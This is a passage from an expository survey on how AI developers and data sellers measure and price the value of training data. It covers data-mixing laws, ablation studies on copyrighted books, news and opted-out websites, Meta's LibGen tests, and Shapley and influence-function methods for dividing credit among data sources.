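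Datasets can also interact differently after pretraining. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Practice on code improved programming but harmed mathematics, while practice on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars had the opposite effect. A collection of such puzzles could therefore help a company post-training a model for mathematics but hinder one post-training a model for programming.

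### Mixing laws without a bonus for pairs

Developers usually fit mixing laws to choose the proportions of data they already have. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, a study from Apple and Sorbonne University, propose two. Their additive law keeps the ordinary terms for parameters and tokens and adds a term for the mixture:

*L* = *E* + 1 / (sum over domains of *C*_k·*h*_k^(γ_k)) + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

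The weight *h*_k is domain *k*'s share, and *C*_k and γ_k (which has a different meaning here) are fitted separately for each kind of text whose loss the law predicts. The domains affect one another because they share a denominator, although there is no separate term for pairs. If one domain raises the denominator from 1 to 2, the mixture term falls from 1 to 0.5. If other domains have already brought the denominator to 2, the same increase lowers the term only from 0.5 to 0.33. With positive constants, this part of the law can represent substitutes but not complements.

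In their joint law, *A* and *B* also depend on the mixture, so the value of adding parameters or tokens does too. The best proportions can therefore change with the size of the training run, whereas under the additive law they stay the same. The joint law has no term for pairs either.

Both laws predicted losses well. Shukor and colleagues fitted them on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 and 7 billion. For seven kinds of text, the additive law's average error ranged from 0.31% to 4.45%. The researchers also used the additive law to choose a mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model, aiming for low loss on a small set of high-quality text. That model had a median score of 58 on a group of standard tasks, compared with 52 for a model trained on the corpus's usual proportions. The laws assume an endless supply of fresh data in every domain, so they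 don't account for the declining value of repeated tokens.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why such laws work. It treats each domain as a long list of skills, from common to rare. Common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, appear in every domain, while rare ones are specific to each domain. A model with limited capacity learns the skills whose absence would raise its training loss the most. If a developer raises the share of legal text, rare legal skills come up more often and displace rare skills from other domains. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition.

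Competition alone would imply that the training mixture should match the mixture of tasks the model will face, which is often not the best choice in practice. The theory therefore adds a second effect: a model performs a skill more accurately after seeing more examples of it. Some domains need more examples than others, so the best mixture gives extra weight to those that are harder to learn. The predicted loss on domain *i* is:

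*L*_i ≈ *c*_i·*x*_i^(−*b*_i) + *A*_i·(*D*·*h*_i)^(−*a*_i) + *E*_i

Here *x*_i is the capacity the model devotes to that domain, which depends on the whole mixture. The middle term depends only on how many of the domain's own tokens the model sees. On 64 models trained with 17 domains, this formula, with 85 fitted constants, had an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law, which had 595.

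In the theory, domains interact only by competing. It leaves out skills that a model can learn only from two domains together, so it can't represent complements like temperature and dew point. This simplification may matter little for predicting loss on ordinary text from each domain, but it could matter more for a task such as scientific programming.

Model size also affects how domains interact. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained small, medium and large models on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Moving from the small model to the large one reduced the loss on mathematics by 2.4 times as much as moving from small to medium, and the loss on general knowledge by 4.3 times as much. They conclude that larger models divide their capacity between domains differently, so two companies with the same data but different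 models may gain different amounts from the same purchase. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also lists poor transfer between models, domains and goals as a weakness of existing data-mixing methods.

| Law | How domains can interact |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary scaling law | Not at all, because it counts only total tokens |
| Hamidieh and colleagues, with pair term | As complements or through interference |
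| Shukor and colleagues, additive | As substitutes, through a shared denominator |
| Shukor and colleagues, joint | Also through the mixture's effect on the value of parameters and tokens |
| Dai and Zheng | By competing for the model's capacity |

### The same dataset and two buyers

*Selling Supplemental Information* (Skënderaj, 2025) uses an example to show how substitutes and complements affect willingness to pay for data. A company sells concert tickets to students, who will pay up to $50, and to professionals, who make up 70% of the market and will pay up to $100. Without data, the company does best by charging everyone $100, which earns an average of $70 per potential customer.

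Now suppose the seller knows who lives in a house and who lives in an apartment. Most people in houses are professionals, so it charges them $100. Apartments contain more students, so it charges $50 there and everyone buys. Its average revenue per person rises to $73.40. If it could identify every student and professional, it would earn $85 per person.

A second dataset records who is married. The only married people are students in houses and professionals in apartments. Marital status alone is useless, because $100 is still the best price for both married and unmarried people. Combined with the housing data, it shows whether each person is a student or a professional.

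| Dataset for sale | Worth to a company with no data | Worth to a company with housing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full identification of students and professionals | $15.00 | $11.60 |
| Marital status | $0 | $11.60 |

The full dataset is worth most to the company that has no data, because the other company already has part of what the dataset offers. The marital data is worth something only to the company that has the data that complements it. A seller therefore cannot rank buyers only by how much data they lack.

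The same reasoning applies to training data. If code and mathematics are complements for programming, a mathematics collection is worth more to a company with a large code corpus than to an otherwise identical company without one. But if the first company already has plenty of mathematics, the overlap could outweigh the benefit of its code. To estimate what the collection is worth to a buyer, the seller would need to know what code and mathematics the buyer already has.

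Complements also complicate purchases from several owners. Suppose two datasets are worth nothing separately and $10 million together. A buyer that already has one would pay up to $10 million for the other, but no buyer would pay $20 million for both. Kulkarni, Shahkar and Mehta (2026), in *How to Price Data*, model perfect complements, which buyers need in fixed proportions, as when a vaccine developer needs patient records from every region. They prove that such datasets always have a set of prices that no seller would gain by changing alone. When the datasets' values add up instead, such prices may not exist even with two sellers.

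Complements also make it harder for a buyer with a limited budget to choose what to buy. Chen and Waggoner show that when pieces of information are substitutes, an efficient procedure can find a selection worth at least 63% as much as the best possible one. When they are complements, no procedure can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value without checking an impractical number of combinations. For training data, each check could mean another training run.

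## What happens when one source is added to or removed from training?

An ablation is the most direct way to measure what a source adds. The developer gives the same tests to the models trained with and without it, and subtracts:

effect = score(holdings + *D*) − score(holdings)

This resembles the formula for willingness to pay, except that it uses test scores instead of profit and leaves out rivals. The difference in scores measures the source's effect only if the two runs match in every other respect, including model design, tokenizer and computing budget. Matching the number of training tokens requires a choice, because removing the source shrinks the corpus. Suppose a developer plans a run of 100 billion tokens and would take 10 billion of them from a publisher. It can train the model without the publisher's text in three ways.

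| What replaces the missing 10 billion tokens | What the comparison measures |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, so the run ends at 90 billion | The publisher's text and the extra training together |
| Fresh tokens from elsewhere | The publisher's text against that other text |
| More passes through the remaining data | The publisher's text against repetition |

A source will look more valuable if it replaces spam than if it replaces textbooks, so the best baseline for a buyer is whatever it would actually do if it didn't buy the source. A developer working in English has plenty of unused web text to train on, while one working in a language with less text may have to repeat the data it already has.

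Two models trained on identical data can get different scores because they started from different random weights, so a small difference between one run with a source and one without it is weak evidence of the source's effect.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to provide evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, using 270,000 hours of processor time. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

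Researchers trained two models from scratch, one on a base corpus of 40 billion words of web text, code, government reports and books out of copyright, and the other on an extended corpus of 82 billion words that added copyrighted books and newspapers. Both models trained for the same number of steps, about three passes through the base corpus or two through the extended one. The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.73% higher on average across Norwegian tasks that included translation, summarising and answering questions.

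The improvement may not be due entirely to copyrighted text. Books and newspapers made up about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words, and the researchers also added foreign-language text to keep the balance between languages the same.

To compare kinds of text, the researchers trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps on different parts of the copyrighted collection.

| Text used in the extra training | Average change from the base model |
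| --- | --- |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

The base model did not get those 10,000 steps, which lengthened training by about 16%, so some of each gain could come from more training rather than from the text. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because all five models had the extra steps, but the collections differed in size. There were 5.3 billion words of fiction and 20.3 billion of nonfiction and newspapers, so training may have repeated the fiction more often.

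The result for fiction also depends on the tests. The model trained on fiction produced the most varied writing, and de la Rosa and colleagues say that Norwegian still needs benchmarks for creative writing and understanding plots. The −1.40% therefore doesn't show that novels would harm a storytelling app.

The benefit of the copyrighted text nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from random weights. They suggest that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data included similar material. In either case, the collection is worth less to a developer that builds on an existing model than to one that trains a model from scratch.

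After seeing the study's results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering their text. The researchers withheld the original models, removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the base corpus, and trained replacements. These performed about as well as the originals.

### Websites that opt out

Website owners can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by obeying. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. In another version they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about 4% more. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from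 each version.

| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
| --- | --- |
| All sites | 42.5 |
| Sites that opted out removed | 42.8 |
| News publishers also removed | 42.6 |

The average score across all ten tests was slightly higher without the sites, but only because of WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The WinoGrande score rose from 52.2 to 57.5, while the average of the other nine tests fell from 41.4 to 41.1. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Fan and colleagues conclude that models lose almost no general knowledge when developers obey the opt-outs.

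The model trained without the sites did perform worse on a more specialised set of factual questions, with losses on facts that came from tables and lists and on false statements written to fool language models.

A second experiment measured the effect on particular subjects. The researchers started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed crawling, then trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from sites that had opted out. Adding medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0. Its score on a set of public health and science questions rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news sites, or mathematics and science sites, had no clear effect on tests of those subjects.

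Medicine may have stood out partly because the medical sites supplied more data, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from news and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion training tokens, the medical pages raised the second score by 0.6 points but lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4. The loss in biomedicine is plausible, but the evidence for it is small differences between single runs.

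### Why a source with no measured effect may still be valuable

**Substitutes can hide a source's value.** Fan and colleagues searched their training data for 50-token passages that matched *New York Times* articles. They found such passages in 0.354% of documents before removing the sites that had opted out, and in 0.267% afterwards. Many of the remaining matches came from other sites, including blogs, that had republished the articles, so the model trained without the newspaper's website still had some of its journalism in its training data.

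The Norwegian results are similar. Newspapers as a group brought one of the largest gains, yet the researchers could drop a billion words of them with no obvious harm. As with the two identical datasets in the previous section, each part can have a marginal value near zero even though the whole is valuable. If the substitutes are free and likely to remain so, the near-zero figure is a fair guide to what this buyer should pay for one more part. But adding up such figures for every publisher would wrongly suggest that journalism is worthless to AI developers.

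**The tests may not cover what a model learns from the source.** Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on all sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without the sites that had opted out answered 27.5%. This difference is also small, but the score fell when the sites were removed, as one would expect, whereas the general tests showed no loss.

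**The model may be too small to benefit.** Those questions each had four possible answers, and neither model scored much above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a far larger model, answered 89.8% correctly without seeing the articles. The small models also scored only 20.2 to 20.8 on CommonsenseQA, where guessing scores 20. If a model can barely do a test, its score won't show much about its training data. Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results hold for larger models, which memorise more.

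### Pirated books as a natural experiment

Outsiders cannot run ablations on the large commercial models, so Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, looked for a nearly accidental split between books that were in the training data and books that were not. They used Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer had put online for training language models.

Their sample had 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages containing a single name, hid the name, and asked six models to fill it in. The name is hard to guess from the passage alone, and people score about zero on similar tests.

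Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, since the included books might also be the ones people discuss most online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a book is in Books3 but should not otherwise affect the models' answers. Books3 has many books from 2011 to 2018 and few from later years, probably because of when the pirate library behind it was most active.

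Suppose, using invented figures, that Books3 contains 80% of the books from some years and 30% of those from other years, and that a model names 15% of the hidden characters in the first group and 13.5% in the second. The 1.5-point gap in accuracy comes from a 50-percentage-point difference in inclusion, so adding a book to the collection would raise accuracy by 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 points. Jia and Nagaraj used a regression for this estimate, which also adjusted for each book's popularity.

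| Model | Estimated gain from inclusion (percentage points) | Gain relative to the model's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 1.3 | 9% |
| Gemini | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude | 1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 0.1 | None detectable |

The gains were larger for obscure books than for popular ones, whose plots and characters also appear in reviews and summaries. This is evidence of substitution in commercial models, and Jia and Nagaraj argue that it should give owners of unusual material more bargaining power. For the most popular books, the estimated effect was negative, which they find puzzling. The smallest model showed no effect, which supports the point about model size.

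The method assumes that publication year affects the answers only through Books3. This may not hold, because newer books have had less time to attract discussion online, and other pirate collections may have similar gaps. The comparison books may also have been in some models' training data. Jia and Nagaraj got the text of every book in their sample from Library Genesis (LibGen), another pirate library, and Meta has trained its Llama models on books from LibGen. If Llama was trained on both groups of books, the estimate for Llama would be too low.

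The outcome is also narrow. It shows that training on a book helps a model recall that book, which matters for a company whose customers ask about books. It provides little evidence about whether the book improves the model's coding or medical advice.

### Meta's own tests

Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its contents were worth training on, according to the court's order in the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). If they were, Meta planned to license those books or similar ones. The judge called the download "a reasonable first step towards training an LLM", as quoted in *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

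An internal document from the case describes two ablations. News Controller's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a repost of a Business Insider article, reports that Meta replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. Performance on BoolQ, a set of 15,942 yes-or-no questions, improved by 4.5% with science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. Gains on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, reached 5.5%.

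Meta used the second design in the first table, replacing one kind of text with another, which is a sensible way to decide what to put in a corpus. However, the article does not give the model's size, the number of tokens, or which text the books replaced. It also equates a 5% gain with almost 800 more correct answers, which is right only if the gain is in percentage points. If the gain is relative to a starting score of, say, 70%, the model got about 560 more answers right.

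Fiction helped Llama on these tests and slightly hurt the Norwegian model on others. Both results can be correct because the languages, tests and replaced data were different, so neither gives a general value for fiction.

AI companies routinely test the effect of adding or removing a training source, and one Meta engineer mentions having done more than 100 such tests for Llama models. Companies rarely publish the results. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, told Business Insider that publishing them could help content owners in negotiations and weaken the companies' position in court.

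### Small trials and full-size runs

Even a large company can't afford a full-size training run for every dataset it is offered, so developers extrapolate from short trials. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when a source is scarce.

One experiment mixed WikiText, a collection of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, with FineWeb, a web collection too large to need repeating. The full run was 3.74 billion tokens, and the short trial was a sixteenth of that. If WikiText makes up 15% of both, the full run goes through it almost five times, while the trial covers less than a third of it. Because the trial never repeats WikiText, it can't show how quickly repetition reduces WikiText's value.

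The correction is to shrink the datasets along with the run. If the trial uses only a sixteenth of the documents from each source, the number of passes stays the same:

passes = (run length / 16 × share) / (dataset size / 16) = run length × share / dataset size

| Run | Total tokens (millions) | Unique WikiText tokens (millions) | Passes through WikiText at a 15% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
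| Full run | 3,740 | 117 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary trial | 232 | 117 | 0.3 |
| Corrected trial | 232 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in the full run was 15% WikiText and 85% FineWeb. The ordinary trial's best mixture was WikiText alone, which missed the best share of FineWeb by 85 percentage points. The corrected trial came within 10 points. With PubMed abstracts in place of WikiText, the ordinary trial was off by 70 points and the corrected trial by 15.

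Ordinary trials could also produce accurate results if the researchers ran them at several lengths and extrapolated the trend. With four lengths, the error for the largest model on WikiText fell to 0.01, lower than with the corrected method, but the trials used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

Zhou and colleagues were looking for the best mixture and did not estimate what a dataset is worth. But a buyer that relies on ordinary trials could make related mistakes. It could overvalue a small dataset, because the trial ends before repetition makes the data less useful. It could also undervalue more data like its own, because its own data seems plentiful in the trial but would need many repeats in the full run.

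The correction failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes in the full run and had too little unique text to learn from in the trial. With three sources instead of two, a single trial length was not enough. The method also assumes that the trial uses the full-size model, so it does not show how to test data on a smaller one. Zhou and colleagues measured loss only on text like WikiText and PubMed, so the best mixture for a commercial product could be different.

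### From benchmark points to money

Vincent told Business Insider that Meta's tests show it can assign value to specific data. They show that it can measure an effect on a benchmark, but a buyer's willingness to pay depends on profit. Roughly:

extra profit = points gained × extra yearly profit per point × years the advantage lasts − cost of using the data

An ablation measures how much a source changes a model's score, but not how long the advantage lasts or how much money it brings in. Suppose a source raises a coding score by two points and the advantage lasts 18 months. If each point brings in $1 million a year, the source is worth $3 million before costs. If each point brings in $10 million a year, it is worth $30 million. Uncertainty about profit can easily exceed uncertainty about the score.

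The profit from each additional point also varies. The classifier, for example, was worth nothing until it reached 80% accuracy. Averages over many tests are especially hard to convert into profit. The Norwegian figure of 6.73% combines scores for translation, grammar, bias and other skills, and no customer pays for that combination.

The best evidence would come from randomly assigning customers to two versions of a product whose models differ only in whether they trained on the source. The company could then compare how many customers stay and how much they spend. This would require finishing both models to a commercial standard, which is expensive, and the effect of one source might be too small to detect. A cheaper approach would be to measure once how spending responds to larger differences in quality, and apply the result to many ablations. Past model releases provide some evidence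 of this relationship, but new models often arrive alongside new prices, features and competing releases.

Computing costs can set a ceiling on the price of a source without any revenue data. If a developer could reach the same performance without the source by spending $5 million more on training, it should not pay much more than $5 million for the source, after adjusting for any difference in the cost of running the finished model. This works only when extra computing can replace the data, which it can't do for facts that appear nowhere else in the training corpus.

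The court's order in Kadrey reports Meta's estimate that generative AI would bring it $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue in 2025, and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. These figures don't show how much money a gain on a benchmark is worth. Multiplying the 2025 figure by a 5% gain on BoolQ would value the books at $100 million to $150 million, but nothing suggests that revenue rises in proportion to BoolQ scores, and revenue is not profit.

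Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, which is closer to evidence of willingness to pay. The talks went badly, partly because publishers often did not hold the rights to license books for AI training. In spring 2023 Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies, and it gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen contained most of the books certain publishers could offer. The books would have affected Llama's scores equally whether or not Meta paid for them, so a licence for those titles could add little beyond legal permission.

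## Can the value of a trained model be divided among its data sources?

A developer that sets aside money for the authors and publishers whose work was used to train a model has to decide how much to pay each one. Ablations can show how much worse the model would be without one source, but those losses don't necessarily add up to the amount set aside.

Write *v*(*S*) for the value of a model trained on a set *S* of datasets, compared with having none of them. The value can be a test score or a sum of money. The leave-one-out value of dataset *i* is the loss from removing it alone:

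leave-one-out value of *i* = *v*(all) − *v*(all except *i*)

Suppose datasets *A* and *B* are identical, and are worth 10 whether you have one or both. Removing either one loses nothing because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0, although there is 10 to divide. If the datasets are instead complements, worth 10 together and nothing apart, each has a leave-one-out value of 10, and the values add up to 20.

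The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of sharing what a group produces together. It is the value a dataset adds when datasets join the corpus one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Of the identical datasets *A* and *B*, whichever joins first gets 10 and the other gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of 5. The two complements also get 5 each, because whichever joins second adds the whole 10.

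For *n* datasets, the formula is:

Shapley value of *i* = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of datasets in *S*, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly those datasets join before *i*.

The case for this formula is that no other rule meets all four of these conditions, which Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, describe as the standard axioms of fairness:

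- **Balance:** the shares add up to the total. Other writers call this efficiency.
- **Symmetry:** two datasets that add the same amount to every possible set get the same share.
- **Zero element:** a dataset that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the total is the sum of two measures, a dataset's share is the sum of its shares under each.

### Copying

The axioms assume a fixed list of datasets, but owners can change the list. If *A*'s owner submits a second copy under another name, the 10 is split equally among three identical datasets. *A*'s owner gets 6.67 and *B*'s owner gets 3.33, although the model is no better.

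Agarwal and colleagues met this problem while designing a marketplace in which, for example, shops sell records of foot traffic to logistics companies that want to forecast demand. The marketplace charges a buyer for the improvement in its forecast, then divides the money among the shops. To discourage copying, it multiplies each Shapley value by a penalty:

payment to *i* = Shapley value of *i* × e^(−λ × total similarity of *i* to the other datasets)

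Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a λ equal to the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) is enough to make copying unprofitable, apart from a small error in estimating the Shapley values. At that setting, each identical dataset elsewhere in the market halves the payment.

| Rule and submissions | *A*'s owner | *B*'s owner | Unpaid |
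| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, one copy each | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Shapley, *A* submitted twice | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| With penalty, one copy each | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| With penalty, *A* submitted twice | 1.67 | 0.83 | 7.50 |

With the penalty, *A*'s owner loses money by copying. But the penalty violates the balance axiom. Half the money goes unpaid even when both owners are honest, because the formula penalizes honest overlap as if it were copying. The penalty also makes sabotage possible, because *A*'s owner can cut *B*'s payment by two thirds by giving up a third of its own.

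Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can treat identical files equally, pay out everything and prevent sellers from gaining by submitting copies. Three identical files under three names look the same whether they come from three owners or two. A rule that meets the first two conditions must give each name a third, so if one of two owners submits the file under two names, that owner gets two thirds instead of half.

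The proof that the penalty works also assumes that copies don't change the model's accuracy. This is doubtful for language models, which can learn more from a second pass through scarce text. But it may still be a reasonable basis for payment, because a developer can repeat text it already has without buying another copy.

### Splitting

An owner can also increase its share without copying any data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which two datasets have value only when used together, so each owner gets half. One owner then splits its dataset into two parts, both of which are needed, and submits them under different names. Each of the three submissions now gets a third, so that owner gets two thirds.

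More generally, if *n* sellers' datasets are all essential and one seller splits its own into *k* essential parts, its payment rises by a factor of *nk* / (*n* + *k* − 1). With two sellers and ten parts, the factor is 20/11, which raises the seller's payment from 5 to 9.09 out of a total of 10.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping near-identical items and calculating Shapley values for the groups instead of the sellers' accounts. They tested this on a simple classifier with eight sellers who had 60 examples each. When a seller submitted duplicates under false names, its payment was 1.74 times the original with ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with grouping. But when the seller divided its data among three names without duplicating any, its payment was 1.60 times the original with ordinary Shapley values and 1.61 times with grouping. Grouping didn't help in that case because the parts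 didn't resemble one another. Only grouping by true ownership removed the gain, and a marketplace would need identity checks to do that.

When the similarity threshold was too low, the method grouped data from unrelated sellers. This made the problem worse, and the factor for the seller who split rose to 1.84.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of splitting a "shell company attack" and shows that it can also earn a seller more when datasets are substitutes whose benefits level off. Whoever joins early gets most of the credit, and a seller with more names has more chances to be early.

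Their solution is to calculate a Shapley value for each item, such as a document or image, and add up the values of the items an owner holds. The owner then gets the same total however it splits the items among companies. In Burnat and Davidson's example, if each of the three parts is one item, the owner of two gets two thirds even before splitting them. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of the usual axioms and keeps a group's value the same however other owners organise their data.

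Valuing every item separately doesn't prevent copying, because a copy counts as another item. It makes the definition of an item matter, since an owner might gain by submitting a book as 20 chapters. It also takes much more computation than valuing a few dozen sources.

### Why developers cannot calculate exact shares

An exact Shapley calculation requires the value of every possible combination of datasets, and finding each value normally requires training a model. Ten datasets have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. If each model took the average processor time of the Norwegian library's 17 models, training 1,024 would take about 16 million processor hours.

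The usual shortcut is to sample random orders instead of trying them all. For 20 datasets, Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee would require about 14,800 orders for 95% confidence that every share is within 0.05 of its true value, with model performance measured from 0 to 1. Each order could involve 20 training runs.

In practice, researchers accept weaker guarantees. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders, trains stand-in models that need less computation, and stores each result in case the same set comes up again. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes another way to reduce computation, which is to stop working through an order once further data adds almost nothing and give the remaining data no credit. Sampling is most practical when there are few sources and each training run is short. For instance, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference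 Optimization* (2025) divides credit among collections of human preferences used in post-training. Faster formulas exist for simple classifiers, and *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates one of them while keeping the data hidden.

A drawback of stand-in models is that they measure contributions to a different training process from the one that produced the actual model, as *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out.

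Small sets of data are a problem for the Shapley formula even with unlimited computing power. The formula gives equal weight to a dataset joining first, second, third and so on, so about half of the weight goes to models trained on less than half of the other datasets. Lee and colleagues note that a language model trained on very little data doesn't produce meaningful results, so much of the calculation could depend on models that no one would use.

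### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without training another model. They ask how the loss on a test text *q* would change if one training example *z* counted slightly less. The calculation estimates how the model's weights would shift, and then how that shift would affect the loss on *q*:

influence of *z* on *q* = gradient(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ · gradient(*z*)

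If the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* also improves predictions of *q*. *H* is the Hessian, a table describing how the training loss curves around the finished model. Its inverse adjusts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains different combinations of weights. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. And because the formula approximates leave-one-out values, its results need not add up to the model's total value.

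Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the training data behind a model's correct answers. They trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, removed the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and trained again. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They used three versions of the influence formula to rank the training sentences for each case. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences contained the pattern or fact, for the best version on the largest models.

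| Pattern or fact | Share of the top ten sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Phrases such as "there are few" | 86% |
| Certain questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

These figures make the method look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But an ordinary keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time.

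The results for facts are more worrying for anyone who wants to pay publishers. In one analysis of the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Sentences with only one name can help a model guess the right answer, so they may deserve some credit. But a publisher that reported a fact could lose money to one that often mentioned Paris. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to unfair compensation.

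*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that influence estimates can be only weakly related to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data.

The best results come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which works backwards through every step of training to calculate more exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the final model. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data, fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on the rest, and compared its actual losses with their predictions. The correlation was 0.97, while two older methods did no better than guessing.

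The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and has to be repeated for each test example. A developer that only wanted to divide one overall score could presumably do the calculation once, using the average loss on all its tests. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to make the calculation practical for many test examples.

However, predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. They also chose what to remove at random, whereas a publisher's archive is a set of related documents, and removing all of them could have effects that random removals don't reveal. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the method works as well for pretraining.

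### Shapley values from a single training run

Wang and colleagues calculate a kind of Shapley value while the model trains. They take each small update to the weights separately and divide the credit for it among the batch of examples behind it:

1. The developer chooses some test text *q* before training begins.
2. At each update, the value of a set of examples is the fall in the loss on *q* that those examples alone would have caused.
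3. Because the update is small, that fall is close to a sum with one term for each example. The term for example *z* is learning rate × [gradient(*q*) · gradient(*z*)], where the learning rate sets the size of the update.
4. When values simply add up, an example's marginal contribution is the same in every order, so its Shapley value is its own term.
5. By the additivity axiom, an example's total credit is the sum of its credits from all the updates.

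The credits add up to approximately the total drop in loss during training. A more accurate version includes a term for interactions between examples in the same batch, which reduces an example's credit when the batch contains others like it.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 small, which has about 125 million parameters. The simpler version took almost no longer than ordinary training, and its estimates of the change in loss at each update were generally within 10% of the true figure. The version with interactions took about twice as long as ordinary training, and its estimates were within 4%.

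They also checked whether the values were useful. About 16% of the training documents had negative values in the version with interactions, meaning that they increased the loss on the test text. When the researchers removed these documents and trained again, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is better evidence than a ranking that looks sensible, because acting on the values improved training. It doesn't show that the payments would be accurate, since a method that recognises bad documents may not divide credit accurately among good ones.

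The method also measures something different from the original Shapley formula. At each update, it estimates the effect of leaving out some examples, but it starts from weights that all the earlier data helped to produce. It therefore doesn't estimate what the model would have been if a publisher's work had been absent from the beginning. The Shapley axioms still hold, but for the sum of these small effects over one training run.

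### What the shares depend on

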